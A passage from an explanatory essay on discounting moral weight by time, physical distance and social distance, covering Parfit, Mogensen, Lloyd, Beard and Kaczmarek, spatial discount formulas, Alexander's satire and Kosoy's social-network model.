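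The last argument is that we owe more to our children than to remote descendants. Parfit takes this argument more seriously than the others because kinship necessarily correlates with time, since our grandchildren cannot all be born before our children. He allows that there might be a discount for kinship but thinks it should level off, since it is hard to see why the fifteenth generation should concern us more than the sixteenth. He also thinks it shouldn't apply to grave harms. For example, if fallout from American nuclear tests were going to kill several people, the government couldn't justify the tests by moving them to the Indian Ocean, where the victims would be foreigners. Tyler Cowen and Parfit reproduced this discussion of kinship in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992).

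### The comparison with space

Parfit ends by comparing time with space. Our families and fellow citizens tend to live near us, so distance in space is also correlated with things that matter morally. But nobody proposes to discount the effects of our acts at "*n* percent per yard".

If a rough correlation with wealth, certainty or kinship were enough to justify δ, a discount rate for time, it would also be enough to justify one for space, and it plainly isn't. Anyone who defends δ by pointing to such a correlation would have to show that it is much tighter for time than for space. That is difficult for wealth or certainty but easier for kinship.

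However, the comparison between time and space is only an analogy when used against someone who believes that time matters in itself. It supports Parfit's claim that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral" only if time resembles space in the respects that matter. The two differ in at least one large respect, since people can act on places in every direction but can't act on the past. (Relativity complicates this, since a fast-moving astronaut would measure the same delay differently.) One could also accept the analogy and conclude that distance matters in both, as Kamm might, although the experiments on directness make that less appealing.

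Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, also recommends thinking of time the way we think of space, but he isn't arguing for a discount rate of zero. He writes about individuals planning their own lives, and points out that economists would never apply a single conversion factor to near and distant cakes, or to chocolate and vanilla ones. He expects an accurate account of how people discount for time to be just as messy.

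### Partiality between generations

The philosopher Simon Caney argues that someone's birth date doesn't make her more deserving or her needs less pressing, and so can't reduce her moral status. Mogensen agrees but thinks this doesn't rule out a positive rate of pure time preference (δ), since partiality doesn't imply any difference in moral status. The rate could instead express the present generation's partiality to its children, its weaker partiality to its grandchildren, and so on. Childless people can have similar ties to nephews and nieces.

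In answer to Parfit's point about grave harms, Mogensen imagines a bystander who could divert a runaway trolley away from five strangers and towards one person. The reasons against diverting it would be much stronger if that person were the bystander's own child. This suggests that relationships can affect the duty not to kill as well as the duty to help, but parenthood is an unusually strong tie. A descendant three centuries away may be more like a fellow citizen than a child, and it still seems wrong to move the nuclear tests so that they kill foreigners instead of compatriots.

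Mogensen also points out that a major climate policy will change who is born. In a few centuries, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy, and so nobody who would have been better off under one. On some accounts of harm, the policy then harms none of them. This is a difficulty for any theory that gives special importance to harming future people, but it does little to show that their welfare should have less weight.

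Mogensen accepts that the discount must level off. Kinship only adds to what we owe everyone, so a descendant's weight falls towards a stranger's rather than towards zero. We may therefore never value a descendant less than a stranger who is alive today. Under this constraint, discounting people 500 years from now at a constant 1.5% a year would require us to value one of ourselves above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". Mogensen suggests that a descendant's weight should probably never fall below 1/500 of our own.

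Even that floor would leave the distant future very important. Lloyd cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that at least a quadrillion people can be expected to live in the future. At 1/500 each, they would count as much as two trillion people today. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, a quadrillion people living a little over 2,300 years from now would count for less than one person today. Mogensen accepts that discounting for kinship may therefore fail to protect the present generation from large sacrifices. In *Discounting for Public Policy*, Greaves (2017) discusses other ways to limit these sacrifices, such as a utility function in which the value of extra consumption falls faster.

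A further problem is that kinship links us only to our own descendants. Many people in rich countries have no family ties to anyone in Bangladesh, now or in 2150. If they must choose between building clinics there now and cutting emissions to help people there later, kinship gives them no reason to favour either. Mogensen responds by considering what humanity should do as a whole, since everyone in the future will be descended from someone alive now. He calls this global collectivism, and illustrates it with two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, who can save two of three drowning people only by acting together. One of the three is Hiroko's son, another is Nadezhda's daughter, and the third is a stranger to both. Hiroko alone has no reason to prefer Nadezhda's daughter to the stranger, but it seems clear that the two women together should save their own children.

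Mogensen leaves open how individual ties combine into a collective one, and the size of humanity's discount depends heavily on the answer. Suppose that partiality halves with each generation, as genetic relatedness does, and that humanity's partiality to a future person is the sum of her living ancestors' partiality. A child's two parents each contribute a half, a grandchild's four grandparents each contribute a quarter, and a great-grandchild's eight great-grandparents each contribute an eighth. The total is always 1, so humanity would have no reason to favour the next generation over the tenth. Mogensen doesn't define kinship by genes, and partiality may well fall by more than half per generation. But if the ties add up this way, humanity's discount would still be much smaller than any one family's.

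### Is the bias social rather than temporal?

On Mogensen's account, people who appear to discount the future may instead be discounting strangers. Nobody alive today will know most of the people who benefit from a policy in 2150, so a preference for earlier benefits could be a preference for people closer to us. A grandmother who saves for her newborn granddaughter's pension may care more about the girl's comfort at 70 than about a stranger's comfort next week.

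Some survey evidence, which Lloyd cites for a different purpose, fits this view. Jacobs and Matthews found that people who were more impatient in their own affairs discounted the future benefits of public policies less than others did. Bechtel and colleagues found no correlation between private impatience and support for four policies aimed at the future. So people probably don't discount future people just out of ordinary impatience, though these results can't show that social distance is the reason. If it is, δ should not be used to represent it, since a rate that depends only on dates would give the granddaughter and a stranger of her age the same weight.

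### Robust Temporalism

Lloyd thinks nearness in time matters even between strangers, and calls this view Robust Temporalism. The main example is a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missiles. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can deactivate only one. Many of the people Lloyd has discussed the case with think she should save the smaller town. Any constant discount rate above about 0.26% a year would favor the same choice.

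Critics of discounting often cite a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that the question concerns how bad the deaths are, not how strong the duty to prevent them is. Other answers in the survey seem more favourable to discounting. Asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match one that saved 100 lives now, respondents gave a median answer of 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. And 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second programme saves ten more lives. But Frederick suspected that asking such questions suggests to people that they ought to discount, and that some respondents doubted whether the later lives would be saved, so the evidence for a widespread intuition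 in favour of discounting is weak.

The intuition might also be a failure of imagination, as Ramsey thought. People picture their own future pleasures and pains less vividly than present ones. Lloyd doubts that this explains the bunker case, because 6,000 strangers in seventy years are no harder to imagine than 5,000 strangers next week, at least if society hardly changes in the meantime.

Lloyd explains why time should matter by appealing to what people can affect. A person's future light cone contains all the places and times that a signal sent from here and now could reach. Lloyd calls it their "region of moral concern", because nobody can have a duty to influence anything outside it. The woman in the bunker and the residents of the first town can all still affect most of the next seventy years. The second missile is due to fire after those years are over, so its victims can do nothing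 about them. Lloyd argues that the woman therefore shares a moral burden with the first town that she doesn't share with the second, and that this could create a special obligation, much as friendship does.

This also gives Lloyd a reply to the comparison with space. If two people need rescuing at the same moment, one nearby and one far away, their light cones are the same size and both lie entirely within the rescuer's. The overlap is the same, so the rescuer has no reason to favour the nearer person. Lloyd allows that some unusual duties, such as protecting a living artist's work from destruction after her death, might carry a slight spatial discount. But even for an artist on the moon, that discount would be smaller than the temporal discount for a neighbour four seconds from now.

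Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that a shared burden of this kind creates any obligation. If members of the present generation had owned slaves, they would have shared a duty to pay reparations, but it would be absurd to conclude that they owe each other more because they could have done this wrong together. Counting only the burdens people actually share does not solve the problem. A divorced man and his ex-wife share duties to their children, but if she and their daughter were trapped in a fire, those shared duties would give him no reason to save his ex-wife first.

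Scale is also a problem. Even over just the next billion years, someone living seventy years from now can reach all but about three ten-millionths of the spacetime we can reach. But the woman in the bunker may save the smaller town only if the later duty is less than five sixths as strong per person. Lloyd says only that the duty grows stronger with the overlap, and admits not yet knowing how to define "degree of overlap" precisely. One could give the next century more importance than the rest of the future, but that would need its own justification, and the most obvious one is that the near future matters more to us.

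Lloyd acknowledges that the argument also doesn't apply to beings who can't act morally. Babies and animals have no moral duties, and so no region of moral concern. On this account, nearness in time would strengthen the duty to save the adults in the first town but not the duty to save their babies. Someone who has the intuition that nearness matters in the bunker case is unlikely to have it only about the adults.

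### Fair shares of care

Beard and Kaczmarek offer a different argument, based on the fact that causes only work forward in time. Only people alive now can help people suffering now, whereas both we and later generations can help people in the future. If everyone gave equal weight to everyone they could affect, future people would receive more care in total. They conclude that we should give more of our concern to the present, so that each person receives an equal share.

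They compare this to a mining accident. Injured miners lie trapped in two shafts, and a narrow tunnel lets rescuers go from shaft A to shaft B but not back, so miners in A can help people in either shaft while miners in B can help only each other. They argue that a rescuer in A who can save one person should give priority to someone in A. In another case, the tunnel runs from shaft C to shaft D. In C, either of two miners could save a third. In D, 200 miners could each save one of 100 others. If a rescuer in C refuses to help, only one other person can save the third miner. If a rescuer in D refuses, 199 others can still help, and 99 of them could also refuse without anyone dying.

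These judgments are plausible, but they concern who should help, and Beard and Kaczmarek themselves say that every trapped miner is equally deserving. As with Alexander's police officers in the last section, a good division of labour can direct helpers towards particular people without giving anyone's welfare less weight. If the rescuer in A learned that nobody in B was going to help, her reason for favouring A would seem to disappear, although nothing about the two shafts had changed. Beard and Kaczmarek recognise a similar difficulty about future people who we know will not help each other, and leave it for later work.

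Only earlier people can prevent some harms. If we cause our own extinction, no later generation will be able to put it right. Beard and Kaczmarek believe that a pure time preference would only slightly weaken our duty to prevent extinction, and would make that duty more important compared with improving an already good future. That may be true if the discount is mild or has a floor, but at a constant 1.5% a year, welfare in 1,000 years has only about one three-millionth of the weight of welfare today.

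Beard and Kaczmarek are also concerned with how much the present generation should have to do. A miner climbing out of a collapsed shaft passes many trapped colleagues. She could rescue them more easily than people on the surface could, but it would be unfair to leave all the work to her. Similarly, it may be cheaper for us to solve a future problem than for our successors, because our investments have longer to grow. They propose that we should have to pay only if the benefits exceed the costs by more than the long-term interest rate. It seems right that efficiency alone doesn't settle who should pay. But the interest rate partly reflects savers' impatience, so Parfit's reply to the argument from democracy applies here too.

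### Why a floor makes plans unstable

Preferences are time-consistent if the plan that looks best now will still look best later, as long as only the date changes. In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz linked time consistency to exponential discounting. Economists commonly take his theorem to show that only exponential discounting is time-consistent, because under it the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them.

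Suppose that a government can save either 100 people in year 50 or 130 people in year 70. The table compares exponential discounting at 2% a year with a discount that starts in a similar way but levels off at 0.2. (The weight after *t* years is 0.2 + 0.8/1.02^*t*.)

| Discount | When the government decides | 100 people in year 50 | 130 people in year 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Now | 37.2 | 32.5 |
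| Exponential | Year 50 | 100 | 87.5 |
| With a floor | Now | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| With a floor | Year 50 | 100 | 96.0 |

The exponential discounter prefers to save the 100 at both times. With a floor, the government plans to save the 130 but switches to the 100 by year 50. While both dates are far away, their weights are similar, so the government prefers to save the larger number. As year 50 approaches, its weight rises faster than the other date's. A government like this might repeatedly plan sacrifices for the distant future and abandon them when the time came.

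Economists often treat such reversals as irrational, partly because other people can exploit them. But Callender notes that Paul Samuelson, who introduced the exponential model in 1937, called many of its assumptions arbitrary and denied that it had any bearing on ethics. Callender argues that non-exponential discounting is often rational for individuals. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, replies that this follows only if discounting for time is permissible, and that the right standard is not to discount at all. A rate of zero is also time-consistent, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer 5% to 0%.

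The philosopher John Broome thinks that policymaking with foreseeable reversals is incoherent. Mogensen replies that we can expect consistency only from a single, unified agent. If one person believes something and another denies it, neither is being inconsistent. A society in year 50 will consist largely of different people with different children, so it can have different priorities without being irrational. This is a good answer for governments, but it doesn't help Lloyd much, since the woman in the bunker is the same person throughout.

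Lloyd argues that even one perfectly moral person can have duties that change in this way. In one example, a man is setting up a charitable foundation to support a museum that will display the discoveries of his wife, an archaeologist. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. Once he remarries, he will have a strong reason to spend the money on cancer research. Today he has a reason to write a charter that prevents this, even though he knows he will be acting morally when he wants to change it.

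The example shows that time inconsistency is not always a moral defect. However, the man's duties change because he has lost one wife and married another, while in the government's case nothing has happened except that fifty years have passed. Lloyd would say this too changes a relationship, because the people in danger have come closer in time. But anyone who doesn't already think nearness in time is a morally important relationship will see no reason for the government to change its mind.

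## Exponential and other discounts over physical space

The simplest way to discount for physical distance is to take the exponential formula that economists use for time and replace the years with kilometres. A person at distance *r* then has the moral weight

*w*(*r*) = e^(−*r*/*L*)

Here e is about 2.718, and *L* is the distance over which the weight falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of what it was. The weight halves every 0.69*L*. If *L* is 1,000 km, a person's weight falls by about 0.1% every kilometre and halves every 690 km.

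### How long is *L*?

Nothing in the formula determines *L*, and the choice makes an enormous difference.

| *L* | Weight at 1 km | Weight at 8,200 km (Leeds to Malawi) | Weight at 20,000 km (the far side of the Earth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 1,000 km | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.000000002 |
| 10,000 km | 0.9999 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| One light year | 1 | 1 | 0.999999998 |

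At an *L* of 1,000 km, a person on the far side of the Earth has a weight of about two billionths. If all eight billion people were there, they would together count for about as much as 16 neighbours. At an *L* of one light year, the same person *loses* about two billionths of her weight, so everyone on Earth counts practically the same. The woman in Leeds, who could restore the sight of one neighbour or of five people in Malawi, should choose the five if *L* is above about 5,100 km and her neighbour if it is below.

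It is hard to see what could settle the value of *L*. The rate at which donations fall with distance is an unreliable guide, because donors also worry about waste and feel closer to their compatriots. When psychologists held directness constant, distance had no detectable effect on judgments of obligation, which suggests an infinite *L*, meaning no discount at all. Many moral quantities are vague, such as how many headaches are as bad as a broken leg, but few have a plausible range as wide as that of *L*, which runs from the length of a street to a light year.

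The discount also depends on how distance is measured. The far side of the Earth is 20,000 km away over the surface but about 12,700 km away in a straight line through the middle. With an *L* of 1,000 km, people there would get roughly 1,400 times as much weight under the straight-line measure as under the surface measure.

### When the total weight is finite

Suppose space is infinite and contains ρ people per unit of volume everywhere. Whether their total moral weight is finite depends on how fast weight falls with distance.

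Imagine a thin shell around the agent, at distance *r* and with thickness d*r*. Its volume is 4π*r*² d*r*, so it contains 4πρ*r*² d*r* people, each with weight *w*(*r*). Adding up all the shells gives the total:

*W* = ∫₀^∞ 4πρ*r*² *w*(*r*) d*r*

More distant shells contain more people, so the total weight is finite only if weight per person falls fast enough to offset this. An exponential discount always does, because the integral of *r*² e^(−*r*/*L*) from zero to infinity is 2*L*³. The total is therefore 8πρ*L*³, and doubling *L* multiplies it by eight. Half of the total comes from people more than about 2.7*L* away, although each of them has less than 7% of the weight of someone at distance zero.

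Under a power law, weight at large distances is proportional to 1/*r*^*p* for some power *p*, so a shell's total weight is proportional to *r*^(2−*p*). If *p* is 2, as in an inverse-square law, the growing number of people exactly cancels the falling weight, so every shell of the same thickness has the same total weight and the sum over all shells is infinite. An inverse-cube law also gives an infinite total, but the sum grows very slowly because each doubling of the distance adds the same amount. The total is finite only if weight falls faster than the inverse cube.

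The next table gives the totals for power laws of the form 1/(1 + *r*/*L*)^*p*, which stay finite at zero distance, in infinite space and on an infinite flat surface. For the surface, ρ is the number of people per unit of area, and rings of area 2π*r* d*r* replace the shells.

| Discount | Weight at distance *r* | Total in space | Total on a flat surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cutoff | 1 up to *R*, then 0 | (4/3)πρ*R*³ | πρ*R*² |
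| Exponential | e^(−*r*/*L*) | 8πρ*L*³ | 2πρ*L*² |
| Inverse square | 1/(1 + *r*/*L*)² | Infinite | Infinite |
| Inverse cube | 1/(1 + *r*/*L*)³ | Infinite | πρ*L*² |
| Inverse fourth power | 1/(1 + *r*/*L*)⁴ | (4/3)πρ*L*³ | (1/3)πρ*L*² |
| Any discount with a floor | Never below some positive number | Infinite | Infinite |

This matters only if the universe contains infinitely many people, because the total weight of the Earth's population is finite under any of these rules. With infinitely many people, a floor on moral weight, which both Lloyd and Mogensen recommend for time, would leave the total infinite.

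### *Newtonian Ethics*

The best-known inverse-square law of morality comes from a satirical essay, *Newtonian Ethics* (Alexander, 2013). Alexander notes that people speak of the "gravity" of an offence, concludes that morality must be a form of gravitation, and sets out to confirm this by experiment.

Alexander imagines a Congolese village where 99 people are starving and sick while the hundredth has a two-storey house, three cars and a plasma television. It is monstrous for the rich man to ignore neighbours ten metres away, but if he lived in New York, 10,000 km away, nobody would think it odd. He would be a million times farther away, so the villagers' claim on him would be a trillion times weaker, and a billion Africans together would count for a thousandth as much as he does. Alexander then calculates that the average American gave $38.02 to overseas charity in a year, about 0.1% of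 the average income, and praises the precision of physics, which he says the social sciences never achieve.

The fit depends on taking ten metres as the New Yorker's distance from himself. In his next example, Alexander puts the money in a person's pocket, one metre from her brain. Using one metre for the New Yorker would have reduced the predicted donation from about $35 to 35 cents. The result is even more sensitive to the exponent. One reader objected that gravity follows an inverse-square law because it spreads out over the surface of a sphere, whereas people live on a two-dimensional surface, where one would expect weight to be inversely proportional to distance. Under that rule, a billion Africans would outweigh the New Yorker by a thousand to one.

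Suppose a dollar does ten times as much good for a beggar as for a passer-by, and moral weight falls with the square of distance. At one metre, her claim to the dollar is ten times as strong as his. At two metres it is 2.5 times as strong, and at three metres 1.1 times. At four metres her claim is weaker than his and he may keep the dollar, so he can avoid having to give it by staying that far away.

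Alexander mocks people who condemn the rich villager but not the rich New Yorker, and who feel they have dealt with a beggar by avoiding her. He proposes an obviously absurd law that would justify them. The satire works well against the view that physical distance matters in itself, but less well against the view that encounters matter, since the villager meets his neighbours every day and the New Yorker doesn't.

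The idea behind the joke was partly serious. Alexander explains in the comments that it came from a discussion of ethics in an infinite universe, where he had suggested letting moral relevance decline with distance. An inverse-square law would not have worked for that purpose, because the total would still be infinite.

### What happens when the agent moves

Exponential discounting is time-consistent, but this stability doesn't carry over to space, where an agent can approach one person while moving away from another.

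Suppose that *L* is 1,000 km and that two people need rescuing, one 1,000 km west of a traveller and the other 1,000 km east of her. She starts walking east.

| Traveller's position | Weight of the person in the west | Weight of the person in the east | East compared with west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 500 km east | 0.22 | 0.61 | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 km east | 0.14 | 1 | 7.4 times |

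Now suppose there are two people in the west and still one in the east. At the start, the traveller prefers to save the two, whose combined weight is 0.74. After walking about 350 km, she prefers to save the one. If she turns back, she will change her mind again, even though nothing has happened to the people in danger and she has learned nothing new about them. The captain of the only rescue boat could charge her to send it west, charge her again to turn it round, and repeat this for as long as she kept walking back and forth.

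If both people were to the east, one behind the other, the traveller's preferences would stay the same until she reached the nearer one. Time always works this way, because every future date lies in the same direction and everyone approaches it at the same pace. The stability of exponential discounting therefore depends on a feature of time that space lacks.

Under any discount for distance, exponential or not, moving can change the relative weights a traveller gives two people. Whatever the discount function, she must give them equal weight when she is halfway between them. If moving never changed their relative weights, she would also have to give them equal weight from everywhere else, including places much closer to one than to the other, so weight couldn't depend on distance at all. So while any constant discount rate is consistent over time, only a rate of zero is consistent over space.

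A defender could measure distance from the traveller's home instead of from wherever she is. Her weights would then change only when she moved house. But this would abandon the intuition that made distance seem important. Kamm's visitor to a foreign country sees children drowning in a pond, and a discount measured from home would give them very little weight.

Alternatively, the defender could accept the instability and say that walking towards someone changes what the traveller owes him. This sounds reasonable if she has arrived at the scene, but much less so if she has walked 350 km and still has 650 km to go.

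### Moving the people who suffer

Moving the person in need causes a worse problem. Suppose a man ten kilometres away is in severe pain, with a welfare of −10. With an *L* of 1,000 km, he contributes −9.9 to the agent's weighted total. If someone drives him 3,000 km away, he contributes only −0.5. The total improves as much as if a doctor had relieved 95% of his pain, but he feels no better. A city council that maximised such a total could improve it by busing homeless people far away. The agent could also improve her total by moving away from people in need.

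Even crossing the street changes a person's moral weight. If *L* is 1,000 km and the street is 20 metres wide, someone who crosses to the far side loses only 0.002% of his weight, but if 50,000 people did the same, their combined loss would equal the weight of one person. With an *L* of 20 metres, each person who crossed would lose 63% of his weight.

The natural reply is that distance weakens duties without changing the value of outcomes. On this view, the man's pain is just as bad 3,000 km away, so driving him there improves nothing, but the agent is required to do less about it. Lloyd defends time discounting as a claim about duties, and Kamm's claim about nearness is also about the duty to aid.

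This is a good reply to the case of the man in pain, but it leaves a difficulty. If the agent's duty to him is weaker once he has gone, she may still have a selfish reason to want him gone. It could be wrong for her to send him away, because he is close and she owes him help now. But if he leaves for reasons that have nothing to do with her, it is hard to believe that she may cancel the help she was about to send, if sending it would be no more of a burden to her than before.

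If distance affects only duties, as the reply claims, the value of an infinite universe is still an unweighted sum over infinitely many people, and the formula 8πρ*L*³ doesn't make it finite. Anyone who wants to use distance to make that sum finite has to apply the discount to value, and so has to explain why moving the man in pain doesn't make the world better.

### Spatial discounting in economics

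Parfit imagined a discount rate per yard and expected readers to find it absurd. Some economists have since developed spatial discount rates, mostly for environmental policy, but these rates usually don't measure the moral weight of distant people.

Perrings and Hannon (2001), in *An Introduction to Spatial Discounting*, observe that decision makers discount environmental effects over space as well as time. They compare growth in the stock of capital, which can justify a positive discount rate over time, with the outward spread of pollution and other side effects from their source, which may justify one over space. They explore this with a simple model of diffusion. If smoke thins out as it drifts, a more distant town suffers less from it, and the discount reflects the smaller harm. This is no reason to give an equal harm less weight because it happens farther away.

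Baum and Easterling (2010), in *Space-Time Discounting in Climate Change Adaptation*, distinguish two reasons for discounting: caring less about the welfare of people elsewhere, and recognising that a dollar does less for people who are richer. Wealth varies between places as well as over time, so an analyst who adjusts for it only over time will get the wrong answer. Their example is compensation for lost crops in Delaware, where a payment to a wealthy farmer generally adds less welfare than the same payment to a poor one, regardless of how far away the farmers are.

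Baum and Easterling also consider the Commonwealth, an association of 53 countries mostly connected with the former British Empire, which helps its members adapt to climate change. They think it does so partly because it favours its members' welfare over other people's, and partly because its institutions are better at helping members. The first reason is a real difference in concern, but its boundary follows the history of an empire. No function of distance could reproduce that boundary, because a member state may be on the other side of the world while a neighbouring country is not a member.

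A spatial version of the Ramsey formula can separate such factors. In *Spatial discounting of ecosystem services*, Yamaguchi and Shah study why people will pay less to protect a natural site the farther away they live. Their theory includes a "pure rate of spatial preference", the equivalent of δ, alongside differences in consumption, population density and the services that nature provides. They find that willingness to pay falls with distance at a rate equal to the difference between the discount rate for those services and the discount rate for consumption. The rate for services already includes physical decay with distance. Someone who lives beside a wetland can walk there every evening, so she may pay more to protect it than someone 200 km away, even if both care equally about everyone who uses it.

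Percoco writes in *Discounting for time and space in infrastructure appraisal* that a positive rate of spatial preference implies an ethical judgement about how far a decision maker is responsible for other people's welfare. Percoco recommends discounting the environmental effects of infrastructure at the "lowest possible" rate over both space and time.

Surveys can't remove the need for such a judgement. Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, argues that an analyst who claims merely to describe how society discounts has already decided whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. Market interest rates, for example, follow "one dollar, one vote", which excludes people who aren't yet born because they have no money. A spatial rate would be at least as sensitive to these decisions. A survey of only the people near a proposed dam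 would favour their area, while a survey of people downstream would favour theirs.

### Exponential discounting and expansion into space

PhilGoetz (2011), in *Rationalists don't care about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that population growth through space can't keep up with exponential discounting over time. On this view, the distant future would not be important at a high discount rate, even if humanity spread to other stars and the number of people grew enormously.

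The model is generous to the future. A civilisation starts at the centre of the galaxy and expands at the speed of light. It makes perfect use of every star it reaches and never exhausts any of them. PhilGoetz treats the galaxy as a flat disc with 100 billion stars, packed most densely in the middle. After *t* years, the civilisation has about 120*t*² stars, minus a small correction for the thinning of stars towards the edge. Welfare in each year is proportional to the number of stars. The weight of that welfare halves every ten years, a rate that PhilGoetz takes from the returns on investments. The weighted total over all time is therefore

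∫₀^∞ 120*t*² × 2^(−*t*/10) d*t* ≈ 720,000

The total is finite even though the number of stars in the formula grows without limit. Growth proportional to *t*² slows in percentage terms, to 20% a year after ten years, 2% after a century and 0.2% after a millennium, while the discount stays at about 7% a year. The two rates are equal after about 29 years, and from then on each year adds less to the weighted total than the year before. Expansion in three dimensions would only postpone this to year 43.

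The first ten years contain only 3.3% of the total, not nearly 97% as PhilGoetz concluded, an error pointed out by a commenter called Dreaded_Anomaly. The first century contains about 97%, and everything after the second century contains about 0.01%. The corrected figures still support the main argument, although the discounter could still care about her grandchildren. If people lived 100 subjective years in each calendar year, and discounted by their own sense of time, the first ten calendar years would contain all but about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ of the total.

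On these assumptions, it would hardly matter even if all life eventually went extinct because it never left one planet. PhilGoetz considered several ways out. Technology might get more welfare from each star, but only until it reached physical limits. A loophole in physics might allow exponential expansion, or knowledge might increase the welfare from each star exponentially forever. Without exponential growth of some kind, the discount outpaces the growth in welfare.

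Many readers replied that the argument refutes the discounting. One, Manfred, observed that people behave in many ways as if they cared about the far future. Another, jimrandomh, argued that a utility function whose consequences conflict with people's actual preferences is the wrong one for them. PhilGoetz answered that gut reactions often conflict with correct calculations, and that exponential discounting is the only consistent kind. But a rate of zero is also consistent, and the conflict here is much larger than an ordinary error of intuition. A rule that implies the extinction of all life is a negligible loss needs a very strong argument in its favour.

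PhilGoetz argues from the rate of return on investments, and Paul Christiano, another commenter, pointed out the problem with this argument. If physics prevents a civilisation from growing exponentially, it also prevents investments from paying exponential interest forever. The evidence for the discount rate would therefore no longer apply in the same distant future that the rate is supposed to make unimportant.

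Market returns are also poor evidence about the weight of future welfare. In the Ramsey formula, a return of 7% can reflect growing consumption even if δ is zero. Steve Rayhawk made the related point in the comments that an investor who cared only about something she planned to buy in the distant future would still prefer money now to money later, because she could invest it in the meantime. Her trades would look like those of someone who cared less about the future for its own sake.

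A discount with a floor gives a very different result. Suppose the weight of future welfare never falls below 1/500, the limit Mogensen suggests for our descendants. In PhilGoetz's model, the welfare protected by the floor would add up to more than the entire exponential total after about 210 years. Since the stars never run out, it would keep accumulating forever, even after the civilisation had filled the galaxy. PhilGoetz also saw a danger in this, because the distant future could then outweigh every consideration about the present, and might seem to justify killing most people now alive if they threatened the expansion.

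## Discounting by social distance

Social distance is how remote people are from each other in a network of relationships. A woman may feel much closer to a sister in Australia than to a neighbour whose name she has never learned. Social distance seems a better basis for moral weight than physical distance or time, because most people think friendship and kinship matter in themselves, but it is harder to quantify. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a toy model that quantifies it for one person, Alice. Kosoy thinks the paradoxes of population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, come from trying to be impartial, and that someone as partial as Alice can avoid them.

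### From interactions to moral weights

The model starts with affinity, which adds up two people's past interactions and gives older ones less weight:

aff_*t*(A, B) = Σ_{*s* ≤ *t*} α^(*t*−*s*) *i*_*s*(A, B)

Here *i*_*s* is the weight of their interaction at time *s*, or zero if they had none, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a chat has a weight of 0.1 and α is 0.9 a week. If Alice and Bob have chatted every week for years, their affinity is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. If they stop, it falls by 10% a week and reaches 0.35 after ten weeks.

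The social distance between two people is the length of the shortest chain of steps that connects them. A direct step between two people has length aff^(−β), where β is a positive number, so a stronger affinity makes a shorter step. If β is 1, the direct step from Alice to Bob has length 1 while they chat every week and 2.9 after ten weeks of silence. If Carol chats with both of them every week, the chain from Alice to Bob through her has length 2. From the seventh week of silence, this chain is shorter than the direct step, so the distance stays at 2. Kosoy would probably let chains run through people who have died, although their influence would fade.

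Finally, the model multiplies each person's welfare *w* by λ to the power of that person's distance from Alice, where λ is between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

*R*_*t* = Σ_*p* λ^(*d*_*t*(Alice, *p*)) *w*_*t*(*p*)

Alice is at distance zero from herself, so her own weight is 1. If λ is 0.05, Bob's weight is 0.05 while he and Alice are in touch and 0.0025 once only Carol connects them. Alice's utility is the sum of these totals over time, with a further discount for delay. Kosoy thinks this discount is probably not exponential.

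### Why λ must be below 1/*C*

Kosoy assumes that every interaction has a limited weight and that nobody can interact with more than a certain number of people at once. Since old interactions fade, each person can have only a limited number of strong ties, and even the strongest tie counts as a step of some minimum length. A chain of a given length therefore has a limited number of steps, with a limited choice of people at each, so the number of people within distance *r* of Alice grows no faster than *C*^*r*, for some constant *C*.

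In physical space, the number of people within a given distance grows only as the cube of that distance, so any exponential discount gives a finite total. In a social network, the number can grow exponentially, so the discount must be steeper than the growth to keep the total finite. Suppose *C* is 10, so every step has length 1 and each person connects Alice to ten new people.

| Steps from Alice | People | Weight of each, λ = 0.05 | Shell's total | Weight of each, λ = 0.2 | Shell's total |
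|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (Alice) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.000125 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,024 |

With λ at 0.05, each shell adds half as much weight as the one before, so the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Raising λ to 0.2 makes each shell add twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. In general, each shell adds *C*λ times as much as the last, so the total is 1/(1 − *C*λ) if λ is below 1/*C* and infinite otherwise, including at exactly 1/*C*, where every shell adds 1.

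The threshold also matters on a finite Earth. Ten steps would reach more people than are alive today. With λ at 0.2, half of Alice's concern would go to the outermost shell, and her own welfare would get about 1/2,000 of the total weight. With λ at 0.05, her own welfare would count as much as everyone else's combined.

Kosoy pictures the network as a tiling of hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance. A map of this space fits inside a disc or ball with Alice at the centre. Tiles on the map shrink towards the edge, so infinitely many fit, and the size of a person's tile roughly represents how much Alice cares about that person.

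The resulting utility function is bounded only if each person's welfare is bounded, although Kosoy describes it as automatically finite and bounded. If nobody's welfare can rise above 10 or fall below −10, a total weight of 2 keeps Alice's total between −20 and 20. If a friend's welfare could rise without limit, so could Alice's total. Her total could even be infinite at a single moment. Suppose one person in each shell had 30 times the welfare of someone in the shell before. With λ at 0.05, each of these people would add 1.5 times as much to the total as the last.

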